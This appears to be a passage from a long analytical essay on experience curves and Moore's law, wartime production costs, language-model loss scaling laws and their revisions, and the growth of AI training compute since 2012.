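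The narrow win for Wright's law is weaker evidence than it seems. A hindcast with Wright's law uses the production that firms actually achieved, which a real forecaster would have to guess. The sample is also unrepresentative, because the database draws heavily on published studies of experience curves. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their closely related data.

The two formulas nearly tied because cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially in almost all of the 62 cases, and Sahal's identity implies that their forecasts are then nearly the same. Nagy and colleagues write that their database had too few examples in which production did not grow exponentially to separate the two. The formula that combined time and cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

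Cumulative production tends to grow smoothly even when annual production is erratic. Suppose a factory has made 350 units, 100 of them last year. If it makes 100, 140 or 180 units this year, its annual production grows by 0, 40 or 80 percent, but its cumulative production grows by 29, 40 or 51 percent. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues worked out this smoothing effect mathematically and concluded that Wright's law can clearly beat a time trend only where production fluctuates a great deal.

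Forecasters who expect present trends to continue can therefore use whichever formula is handier, and many still try both. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compares three versions of Wright's law with one of Moore's law for the non-panel costs of solar power. The choice matters to a government that wants to know whether buying more solar panels will make them cheaper. If production growth sped up, costs would fall faster under Wright's law but at the same rate as before under Moore's law.

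### Demand set by a war

Falling costs can also raise production, because cheaper goods sell better. The economist William Nordhaus built a model to show this. Suppose that nobody learns anything from production, and that cost falls by 10 percent a year because of scientific progress elsewhere. Demand would grow by 20 percent a year at constant prices, and each 1 percent cut in price raises sales by another 1 percent. Production then grows by 30 percent a year, and a researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find b = 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33. This means that cost falls by 21 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, almost exactly Wright's figure, even though production caused none of the fall.

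Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, studied American military production in the Second World War as a case in which buyers did not respond to price. Defense spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the army ordered what its commanders needed. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that in a war "the criterion is not low costs but victory." Production also rose steeply, leveled off and then fell, so cumulative production did not simply rise in step with time.

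Ford began making an armored car in May 1943. Output peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the following spring, yet the hours of labor per car kept falling. Cumulative production was still rising, though more slowly.

The researchers assembled three data sets. The first has monthly labor hours for 152 series, mostly aircraft at particular plants, along with ships and Ford vehicles. The second, which Greenwald found in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives, has unit costs for 523 military products at an early and a late date. The third has indexes of contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each data set, they estimated an equation with one term for the growth of cumulative production and one for the passage of time.

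| Data | Average monthly fall in cost | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Separate fall per month from the time trend | Time trend's share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor hours | 6.6% | 14% | 2.2% | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.8% | 4% | 0.4% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.8% | 7% | 0.4% | 54% |

When the researchers fitted the labor data to cumulative production alone, hours fell by 20 percent with each doubling of production, as Wright had found. Allowing for time reduced this to 14 percent in their preferred model, which compares changes from month to month. Experience and time therefore both seem to matter. The published paper, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), reports that experience and outside progress contributed in "roughly similar proportions."

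This is the best evidence available on the question, but it does not fully separate the effects of production and time. Cumulative production and time were still correlated at between 0.6 and 0.9 in the wartime data, compared with more than 0.9 in peacetime studies of chemicals. When the researchers let each branch have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the labor result held. They also had to estimate how much each industry had made before the war, since a firm that starts with more experience takes longer to double it. For aircraft, they assumed prior production equal to 20 percent of wartime output. Under a wide range of other plausible assumptions, the time trend's share stayed below about 70 percent.

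The time trend is harder to interpret. In the labor data it amounts to a fall of about 23 percent a year, far faster than productivity normally improves in peacetime. Factories were installing new machinery and federal research spending was growing very quickly, but the researchers had no product-level figures for either. Much of this spending was a response to the same wartime demand. The equation may therefore attribute to time some of the decline that demand caused, which would make the effect of demand larger than the table implies.

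The other uncertainty is whether costs fell because of experience or because factories were running at high volume. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer found almost no separate effect of the monthly production rate. Boeing's main plant in Seattle seems to be an exception. Mishina shows that a B-17 bomber took 142,837 hours of direct labor in September 1941 and 15,316 in August 1944. Boeing then cut production, and by December the figure had risen to 21,357. Wright's law cannot explain the increase, because cumulative production never falls. But Boeing was also converting the plant to a newer bomber, and that disruption may have added more hours than the lower volume did.

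Some researchers doubt that effort matters much. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) presents a model in which inventors combine existing ideas and performance improves exponentially with time. In the model, a technology's rate of improvement depends at least partly, and possibly largely, on how its components interact and how its design responds to scaling, and less on investment and talent. This is close to Kevin Kelly's view of chips. The model can explain why transistors improved so much faster than wind turbines, but that difference does not show that either technology would have improved as fast without buyers.

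### What this means for Moore's law

If the cost of a component depends on both time and production, its annual rate of decline has two parts:

m = a + b × r

The term a is the progress that would happen without growth in production, and b × r is the part that comes with that growth. The transistor figures show how much the split between the two terms matters. Suppose growth in cumulative production had slowed from 79 to 34 percent a year, which halves the continuous rate r.

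| Assumed cause of the decline | Fall in cost per year | Cost after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 39% | 0.7 |
| Half time, half production | 31% | 2.4 |
| Production only | 22% | 8.3 |

The middle row uses the rough wartime split, which nobody has shown to hold for chips. Aircraft factories mostly repeated fixed designs, while chipmakers changed theirs every few years. Reverse causation is also probably strong for chips, because cheap transistors led designers to use far more of them. Applying the wartime method to chips would require a period when demand changed for reasons unrelated to price. The booms and gluts that swung memory prices in the 1990s do not qualify, because price influenced demand in both.

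Still, if production explains even a quarter of the decline, Moore's law depended on customers buying chips in growing numbers, not just on the passage of time. This fits the gap in Moore's 1975 graph, which covers years when complex chips had few customers.

### How belief can lower costs

Buyers have good reason to wait if they think costs fall with time, but not if they think costs fall with production and nobody else will buy first. Producers who think costs fall with production have a reason to build early and sell cheaply. BCG's first client for the idea had kept cutting its costs but survived only as a marginal competitor, because larger rivals were further down the same curve. A firm that accepts this lesson will build capacity before the demand exists, and the extra output then lowers its costs, so the forecast comes true partly because the firm acted on it.

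Suppose that confident investors add 10 percentage points to the yearly growth of demand for a product whose cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. By Nordhaus's equations, its cost then falls about 3 points a year faster. The lower price also attracts buyers who have no opinion about the future, and their purchases add to production and lower costs further. If each 1 percent price cut raises sales by 1 percent, the extra decline settles at almost 5 points a year.

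Expecting more production can also lower costs by encouraging research. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues describe a study of a chemical company by Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen, who argued that past production lowered costs mainly because it led managers to expect more production. That expectation gave managers reason to pay for research on making the product cheaply. On this account, a company that expected its sales to collapse would stop the research, and its costs would stop falling even though it kept its experience.

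Governments have acted on the same reasoning when they subsidize a young industry to increase its output and so lower its costs. Wright ran American aircraft production during the war and reputedly used his law to forecast costs. Government negotiators often used it too when they agreed prices with aircraft makers. The wartime record is therefore not entirely independent of belief in the law, although contracts also let the government revise prices once it knew the actual costs, which limited how much a forecast could influence costs.

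The mechanism also works without belief in the trend. The army bought tanks and bombers because it needed them, and they became cheaper anyway. Production and the spending that goes with it lower costs, whatever the motive. Confidence does not determine the exponent, which sets how much costs fall with each doubling of output. If the fitted curves measure the effect of production, ten doublings would cut the cost of a transistor by 99.7 percent and the cost of a wind turbine by 39 percent, however firmly investors believed in both.

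## How a language model's loss falls with training compute

The study of wartime production relied on output set by the army's orders, and output still rose with time for much of the war. Researchers who train neural networks have an easier task because they choose the inputs. They can train a small network on a lot of text, or a large network on very little, and measure the loss each time.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, and the model's loss is the average over a large sample of text. A model that treated 50,257 tokens as equally likely would have a loss of 10.8. A loss of 1.94 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives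 to the correct tokens is about 14 percent.

### The power laws of 2020

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. The networks had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When plotted against each input on logarithmic axes, the losses lay close to a straight line.

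| Input | Scaling exponent | Fall in loss when the input doubles | Increase needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5.1% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6.4% | about 1,500 times |
| Training compute | 0.050 | 3.4% | about 1 million times |

Each line holds only while the other inputs are plentiful, and the line for compute assumes that the developer divides it well between enlarging the network and training on more text. The slopes are very shallow, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the law's influence instead to its range, since the lines held over many factors of ten. A researcher could therefore train a few small networks and estimate the loss of a much larger one.

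Kaplan and colleagues did not present the formulas as fundamental. The constants that set the height of each line depend on the vocabulary. The lines must also flatten eventually, because the loss cannot fall to zero on text that is partly unpredictable, though they saw no sign of flattening in their runs.

### Dividing compute between parameters and text

The 2020 results also implied that a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this rule. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

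Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that these models were too large for the amount of text they had seen. The group, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 networks of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which remains because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

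To test their conclusion, the group trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula predicts Chinchilla's loss in three steps.

1. 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,870, and 406.4 ÷ 4,870 = 0.083.
2. 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,520, and 410.7 ÷ 2,520 = 0.163.
3. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so this run needs 6 × N × D, or about 5.9 × 10²³ operations (FLOP). Gopher used nearly as much compute to train a network four times as large on a fifth of the text. The same loss formula gives it a loss of 1.99.

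The best split follows from the same formula. Compute is proportional to N × D, so a developer can make the network 1 percent larger and use 1 percent less text for the same cost. The change lowers the second term by about α percent and raises the third by about β percent. At the best split the two effects cancel, which means that

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed proportion as compute C grows. For that to happen, N must grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Substituting either of these into the formula gives

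L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β)).

Exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give a combined exponent of 0.154. The group also estimated the best split by two methods that did not use this formula. All three methods gave nearly equal growth rates for parameters and tokens. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be about three times as large and train on about three times as much text.

The exponent of 0.154 is larger than the 0.050 of 2020, but it applies only to the part of the loss above E. Ten times the compute removes 30 percent of that part, which would lower Chinchilla's total loss by 4 percent, from 1.94 to about 1.86. Halving the part above E takes about 90 times the compute.

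### Why the two results differed

Part of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Engineers usually lower it toward the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. In the 2020 experiments, every network followed a schedule that ended after about 130 billion tokens, so a loss measured earlier was higher than the same network could have reached on a schedule that ended at that point. This made short runs look worse than they were and, according to Hoffmann and colleagues, contributed to the conclusion that network size should grow much faster than data. Most of the 2020 networks were also small, many with under 100 million parameters, and the best-loss curve bends slightly as compute grows.

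Another difference was how to count parameters. Kaplan's group left out the embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers, because this gave "significantly cleaner scaling laws." Leaving it out changes the count much more for small networks than for large ones. By the formula in the 2020 paper, a network with two layers of width 128 has about 390,000 parameters outside the table and 6.4 million in it. In a network with 48 layers of width 1,600, the table adds only about 5 percent to the count.

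*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) started from the 2022 formula, left out the embedding table, and considered only networks of the sizes Kaplan's group had used. The best network size then followed a power law of compute only approximately, but a power law fitted over that small range came close to the 2020 result. Experiments on tiny networks supported this. The 2020 rule was therefore a fair summary of a narrow range, and the error came from extending it to networks hundreds of times larger.

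Hoffmann's group also compared the two rules directly. At 10²¹ FLOP, they trained one network of 4.74 billion parameters, close to the 2020 recommendation, and one of 2.80 billion, close to their own. The smaller network reached a lower loss. Chinchilla beat Gopher on all 19 parts of a standard collection of test text, but this is weaker evidence because Chinchilla also used an improved training method that Gopher lacked.

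### The constants change again

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI tried to repeat the 2022 fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 runs from a published graph by reading the position and color of each dot. The 2022 constants fitted these points poorly.

The first was rounding the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the text term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. In the Chinchilla example, the unrounded exponents lower the prediction from 1.94 to 1.92. The second was a fault in the fitting program, which averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit, as the original team confirmed. The fault also explains why the reported uncertainty ranges were so narrow. The Epoch group estimated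 that ranges that narrow would require about 600,000 runs.

| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss, E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited parameters (70 billion) | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Loss from limited text (1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Combined exponent for compute | 0.154 | 0.178 |

The two fits predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but split it into very different components, and their predictions diverge at larger scales. For a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, the 2022 constants give a loss of about 1.81, slightly below the refit's estimate of the lowest possible loss.

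The refit strengthened the practical conclusion. At the best split of compute between parameters and text, α times the parameter term equals β times the text term. With the 2022 constants, these products are 0.028 and 0.046 for Chinchilla, which suggests that it still needed more text. With the new constants, both are about 0.028. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected one implies about 20, the ratio that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla and that its other two methods had supported.

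### How this differs from Moore's revision

In 1975 Moore revised his forecast from doubling every year to doubling every two years. No experiment in 1965 could have shown how many components firms would put on a chip ten years later, and both rates could be right for their own periods. The 2022 correction, by contrast, fixed a claim that was already wrong for large networks in 2020. Researchers could have found the error that year by matching each learning-rate schedule to the length of its run, and anyone with enough computers can repeat the comparison now.

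The episode is also a rare test of whether believing in a scaling law can make it true. For about two years, leading developers followed a mistaken rule and spent large sums on models that it recommended. Unlike Merton's depositors, who could ruin a sound bank by expecting it to fail, developers could not lower Gopher's loss by expecting a large network to make up for a shortage of text. Their belief did limit the evidence, because while they kept training on about 300 billion tokens, hardly any of their large runs could have shown that the rule was wrong.

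### Forecasts published before the run

Until recently, most evidence for scaling laws came from curves researchers had fitted to finished runs. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, has begun publishing its forecasts in advance. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the documentation for a family of open models, the team fitted a scaling law to small runs and extrapolated it to 300 times as much compute. The team then trained a model with 25 billion parameters on about 600 billion tokens, using 10²³ FLOP, and the final loss was within 0.2 percent of the forecast.

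This is a demanding test because a forecaster who expected no improvement from 300 times the compute would, by a rough estimate from the 2022 constants, have predicted a loss more than 20 percent too high. In May 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reported a similar test with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team had forecast a loss of 2.252 about a month earlier, and the finished model's loss was slightly lower.

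Researchers still disagree about the formula. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, object that adding separate terms for parameters and text assumes that the benefit of a larger network does not depend on how much text it sees. They found that increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the 2022 formula allows. Their version raises the sum of the two terms to a power k before adding E:

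L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

If k is 1, this is the 2022 formula. For any other value, the two inputs interact, as they did in one of the 2020 formulas. On the group's own runs, the average error for the largest, most distant cases fell from 5.2 to 0.7 percent. On a bigger collection of runs by another team, it fell only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. Within the range of the data, the old formula's error was already below 1 percent. The choice of formula matters mainly for extrapolation, where the two estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters eventually differ by a factor of 100.

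Wright's law is hard to separate from Moore's, and scaling experiments can have a related problem. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, the network and the text always grow together, so it is impossible to tell from the losses which of them caused the improvement. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested 24 published designs for this weakness and found that 13 varied the ratio too little. Most of the 13 fell modestly short, so their fits are still usable near the ratios they tested. The team also trained about 1,900 small networks, and fits from designs with varied ratios predicted new runs better in 97 percent of comparisons.

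As of 2026, the basic result has therefore held up well, but the constants remain unsettled. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) points out that a fitted law applies only to the kind of data it was fitted to, so its constants do not carry over from one collection of text to another.

### Why expectations do not move the curve

None of these formulas includes the date or researchers' hopes as an input. If every laboratory stopped training for ten years and someone then repeated one of Hoffmann's runs with the same text, network and procedure, the loss should be the same, apart from a small difference due to chance. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) did find considerable variation between networks that differed only in their random starting points, enough that several small runs can sometimes be more informative than one large one.

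Expectations affect which training runs take place. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that developers have raised the training compute of leading language models about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, with a combined exponent of 0.154, the reducible loss falls by about 22 percent a year. If compute only doubled each year, the loss would fall by about 10 percent a year. Such a slowdown would bend the curve of loss against time but not the curve of loss against compute.

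This makes a scaling law more like Dennard's rules for shrinking transistors than like Moore's law, and like those rules, it could fail outside the tested range. One known limit is that the 2022 formula assumes the network sees mostly fresh text. Hoffmann's group claimed that the best split is similar for different datasets, but limited that claim to networks that read each text no more than once.

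### Where the exponents might come from

A standard theoretical argument implies that both exponents should be about one half. Hoffmann and colleagues mention it as a reason for choosing their formula, but the measured values were lower. Several newer theories would explain the measured values by the structure of the data.

In a simplified model, text contains a huge number of patterns, from common grammar to obscure facts, and learning the k-th most important one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to k^(−1.34). A network with room for only the first n patterns misses the rest, which together add a loss roughly proportional to n^(−0.34). If n grows in proportion to the number of parameters, this loss is the parameter term of the 2022 formula. Each doubling of the network reduces that term by only 21 percent, because the patterns it adds are less important than the ones it already has.

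In 2022 the physicists Maloney, Roberts and Sully worked out a more careful version for a model simple enough to solve exactly. According to a summary by IAIFI, a research institute for physics and AI, they assumed that a few directions account for most of the variation in the data and that the rest decline in importance as a power law. The network preserves this pattern as it transforms the data, so the loss also becomes a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of data. In their model, it is best to increase the two in proportion, much as DeepMind found by experiment.

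Yasaman Bahri and colleagues proposed a geometric explanation in 2021. Real examples occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs, which the researchers treated as a surface with d dimensions. A network has to fill in the gaps between the examples it has seen, and with D training examples the gaps shrink in proportion to D^(−1/d). Halving them takes twice as many examples on a line but about a thousand times as many on a surface with ten dimensions, so more complicated data should have a smaller exponent. In a second case they described, the error comes mainly from random variation between finite samples, and the shape of the data matters much less.

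Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, has argued that scaling laws are mainly a property of datasets, with the architecture affecting the coefficients. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a network to a telescope, where more parameters are like a wider lens and more training text is like a longer exposure. Either one reveals fainter detail, but only if the data contain it. A network would soon learn everything in simple data and would have nothing to learn from pure noise.

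Other kinds of data give some support to these theories. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the 2022 formula to networks trained on particle-physics data instead of text. The formula worked, but the exponent for data was much smaller than for language, as one would expect if the data determined the exponent. However, the networks also had a different design.

The theories explain why a power law is plausible better than they explain why its exponents are 0.34 and 0.28. They mostly assume that the patterns in the data follow a power law, and it is still unclear why human writing would have this property. Epoch's researchers note that theorists had taken an interest in the 2022 estimates. But the data exponent of 0.28 was the result of a fault in the fitting program, and the refit raised it to 0.37.

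### How much of the smoothness do engineers create?

People write the text, choose which text to use, design the network and decide how to train it. Most ways of doing this produce a bad model. Millidge argues that steady improvement with scale requires a suitable training objective, rich data, a stable network, a good training algorithm, and computer systems that can run it all. In Millidge's account, researchers took time to discover scaling because enlarging a network brought little benefit until they had solved these problems well enough.

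Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how the search for good hyperparameters affects scaling laws. Hyperparameters are the settings engineers choose before training, such as the learning rate. They trained small networks of 4 million to 34 million parameters. When they tried four combinations of hyperparameters at each size and kept the best, no scaling law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. A law appeared at 64 combinations and was accurate at 256.

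This is because good settings are rare for small networks. Among the smallest, only 7.9 percent of random combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million parameters. With four random tries, the chance of finding at least one such combination is 28 percent for the smallest networks and 73 percent for the 134-million-parameter ones. Someone who stopped at four tries would see scattered points and could reasonably conclude that no law existed.

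A researcher's expectations can affect the evidence, because one who expects a smooth curve will keep tuning, while one who doesn't may give up. Supercomputer designers who aimed for a fixed rate of improvement helped set the pace, but tuning uncovers a limit, the lowest loss that a network's size, training text and design allow. Picking the best of 256 runs at each size would probably produce some kind of falling curve, but that alone would not make the curve predict the loss of larger networks. Lourie's group checked their curve on networks of up to 268 million parameters, and they warn that small errors grow when researchers extrapolate from models this small.

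Analysts' choices also make the trend look cleaner. Besides leaving out the embedding table, researchers have used fitting methods that give little weight to outliers. Epoch's refit dropped five runs with unusually high losses, up to 70 percent above those of other networks with similar compute. Nobody has explained those runs, but including them did not support the 2022 constants either. Videau and colleagues used near-optimal settings for every network so that bad tuning would not obscure the effect of scale, which they describe as "providing a clean target" for the fit. How researchers count parameters may matter less than it once seemed, since Lourie's group tried six ways and got a reasonable law from each.

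A scaling law, like Moore's 1975 graph, describes a limit. Moore left out most chips because they fell short of the manufacturing limit, and many real networks fall short of the scaling law. Researchers can return to any point on the scaling curve and search harder for a better network, but nobody could go back to 1967 and build the chips that were missing that year.

Uneven tuning could still distort the slope. If a team tunes its large networks carefully and its small ones carelessly, the small ones will have needlessly high losses, and the curve will look steeper than it should. A 2025 survey by Li and colleagues, which Lourie's group cites, found many published scaling laws hard to reproduce, especially those based on networks of 100 million parameters or fewer. Differences in tuning probably cause some of the scatter in published exponents.

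Unpublished failures are harder to assess. Engineers who trust a scaling law have reason to treat a loss well above what the law predicts as a sign of a software bug or a bad setting. They may then fix the fault and train again, and outsiders see only the second result. This is mostly harmless, because bugs do raise the loss and fixing them shows what the network can do. But the same habit could hide a real breakdown of the law. If every run above a certain size had a higher loss than predicted, a laboratory might spend a long time looking for bugs, and the published results would end at the last run that fit the law.

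Published forecasts are the best protection against this, since a team that has announced a number cannot drop a disappointing run unnoticed. Marin's forecasts were accurate, but they were tested only at 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used about three times as much in 2020 (by the same formula, 6 × N × D), and the leading models of 2026 use thousands of times more than GPT-3 did. Companies have not published most of the evidence that the curve continues for those models.

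Engineering probably explains much of the smoothness of published curves, especially for small networks, and some of the variation in their slopes. It does not explain why the best achievable loss follows a simple formula closely enough for a team to predict it at 300 times the compute.

### What would count against a scaling law

Lang complains in *Leon Lang's Shortform* that "scaling breaks down" can mean several things. The loss might stop following the power law. It might keep following it while the model gets no better at useful tasks, or the model might get better too slowly to be worth the money. A fall in investment would be evidence about whether the improvement is worth the money, but not about whether the loss still follows the power law.

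In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) similarly distinguish two versions of the scaling hypothesis. The weak version holds that a model's loss on unseen text falls as a power law of compute. The strong version adds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls. They argue that researchers can refute the weak version, because the loss might flatten, but cannot refute the strong version as usually stated, because it does not specify which ability will appear or at what scale. If a larger model lacks an expected ability, a supporter can always say that a still larger one will have it.

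They add two further objections to the strong version. First, citing work by Schaeffer and colleagues, they note that an apparent jump in ability can come from the choice of test score. If a test gives credit only for a perfectly correct answer, steady improvement on each digit of a sum can show up as no progress and then a sudden rise. Second, human tests may not measure the same thing in a machine. People who do well on one reasoning test tend to do well on others, which is part of the reason for thinking that the tests measure a common ability. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models.

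Rushing and Gomez-Lavin are right about the difference, but the weak version is harder to refute than they suggest. The 2022 formula already predicts some flattening as the loss approaches its floor, E. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an analysis based on Marin's models, shows why the formula needs a floor, since a straight line without one predicts losses that are too low at very large compute. But nobody knows E precisely. The particle-physics fit could not distinguish a floor of zero from one of about 0.2, and the two fits to DeepMind's language data put it at 1.69 and 1.82. If a larger run lowers the loss from 1.90 to 1.85, it removes 24 percent of the reducible loss by the first figure and 60 percent by the second. A supporter could therefore adjust the floor after a disappointing run and keep the law.

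Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's range for the exponent, 0.1 to 0.35, also excludes the 0.050 that Kaplan's group measured for compute. A fair test has to state the constants, the input and the training recipe in advance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin similarly recommend that researchers register their predictions and methods before running experiments, and Marin has since done so for loss.

They call the weak version "uninteresting" on its own, because people care about loss mainly for what it implies about ability. But the weak version matters more to the question of belief, because it is the part of the scaling hypothesis that researchers have tested most directly. The strong version could also become testable if its supporters made it specific. Marin, for example, uses its small models to forecast scores on named tests of knowledge, programming and arithmetic, and those forecasts can turn out to be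 wrong.

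## The growth of training compute since 2012

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its training compute, but not how much compute developers will use in the future. Developers have increased training compute steadily since 2012, and this trend over time is the closest thing in AI to Moore's law. In the formula y(t) = f(x(t)), x(t) is the compute trend and f is the scaling law.

### OpenAI's estimate of 2018

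OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of 15 well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go. Where possible, it counted operations directly. AlexNet trained on 1.2 million images, going through the full set 90 times, and a prediction for one image took 0.75 billion multiply-add steps. Each step counts as two operations, and training takes three times as many operations as prediction because the network also has to compute its corrections, so the total is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

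When too little was known about a network, OpenAI estimated its training compute from the hardware and training time. AlexNet trained for five or six days on two graphics chips (GPUs), each capable of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at a third of full speed, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

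AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. On the fitted line, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is about an 11.5-fold increase per year.

OpenAI later added systems going back to 1959 and found that compute doubled about every two years before 2012, much more slowly than afterward. Booms and busts in AI funding hardly affected this trend. The older estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the pace roughly matches Moore's law, as one would expect if researchers kept using whatever computers their usual budgets could buy. OpenAI attributed the later speed-up partly to better chips but mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were "willing to pay the economic cost of doing so."

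### What the 2018 line implied for 2026

Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth "astoundingly fast" and asked what would follow if it continued. At one doubling every 3.4 months, compute would double almost 32 times between the end of 2017 and the end of 2026, growing by a factor of about 3.6 billion. The largest training run would go from AlphaGo Zero's 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP to about 5 × 10³² FLOP in 2026. The largest known AI data center, which has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, would need more than 30,000 years to finish that run at a third of its theoretical speed.

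OpenAI expected cost to end the trend at some point and claimed only that it might last several more years. It thought the absolute limits were far away because it estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. But if the trend had continued, the hardware for a single run would have cost $1 trillion by around 2024. This assumes that it cost $5 million in 2018 and that a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computing each year, so the bill grew about eightfold a year.

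Actual growth has been much slower, though still very fast. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore's law (1975 version) | 1.4 times | 24 months | 8 times |
| Epoch AI, since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months | about 15,000 times |
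| OpenAI, 2012 to 2017 | 11.5 times | 3.4 months | about 2.4 million times |

Epoch estimates that training compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. Multiplying GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP by that factor gives about 3 × 10²⁷ for the largest runs of 2026, so the 2018 line overshoots by a factor of more than 100,000. Epoch's 90 percent range of four to six times a year corresponds to growth of 4,000-fold to 47,000-fold over six years.

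Some of the change in slope comes from the choice of systems, since OpenAI mixed image, speech, translation and game-playing programs while Epoch counts only language models. But growth also seems to have slowed early, as the initial rate, like Moore's annual doubling, was too fast to sustain. GPT-3, in 2020, used only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the 2018 trend, it would have used about 450 times as much.

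### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

A training run's compute is the number of chips times the speed of each chip times how long they run. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor, using models since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time. Because the factors are multiplied together, each one's share of the growth is calculated using logarithms.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth (rounded) |
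|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 times | 27% |
| More chips | 1.69 times | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 times | 33% |
| Product of the three | 3.65 times | |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17 times | |

The product falls short of the measured rate, and over six years the difference would compound to more than a factor of two. The cause is missing data. Some developers disclose how many chips they used but not the length of the run, or the reverse, so each of the three trends describes a slightly different set of models. When Epoch took only the models for which it knew all three numbers, multiplied them for each model and fitted one trend to the results, it got 4.27 times a year, statistically indistinguishable from 4.17.

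Developers have also used more of their chips' computing capacity. Epoch had estimates of this for only 22 models, which suggested a gain of about 10 percent a year, so it left this factor out.

The two hardware factors together give growth of about 2.4 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) used different data and found a similar rate of 2.5 times a year for the performance of the leading machines, which had doubled every nine months. Their hardware cost had doubled every year and their power needs every 13 months.

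Of the factors behind the growth in training compute, only the improvement in chips would continue if every AI developer froze its budget. Chip companies do the engineering, and developers benefit whenever they replace old chips with new ones. The length of a training run is mostly the developer's choice, since a longer run costs more and delays the finished model.

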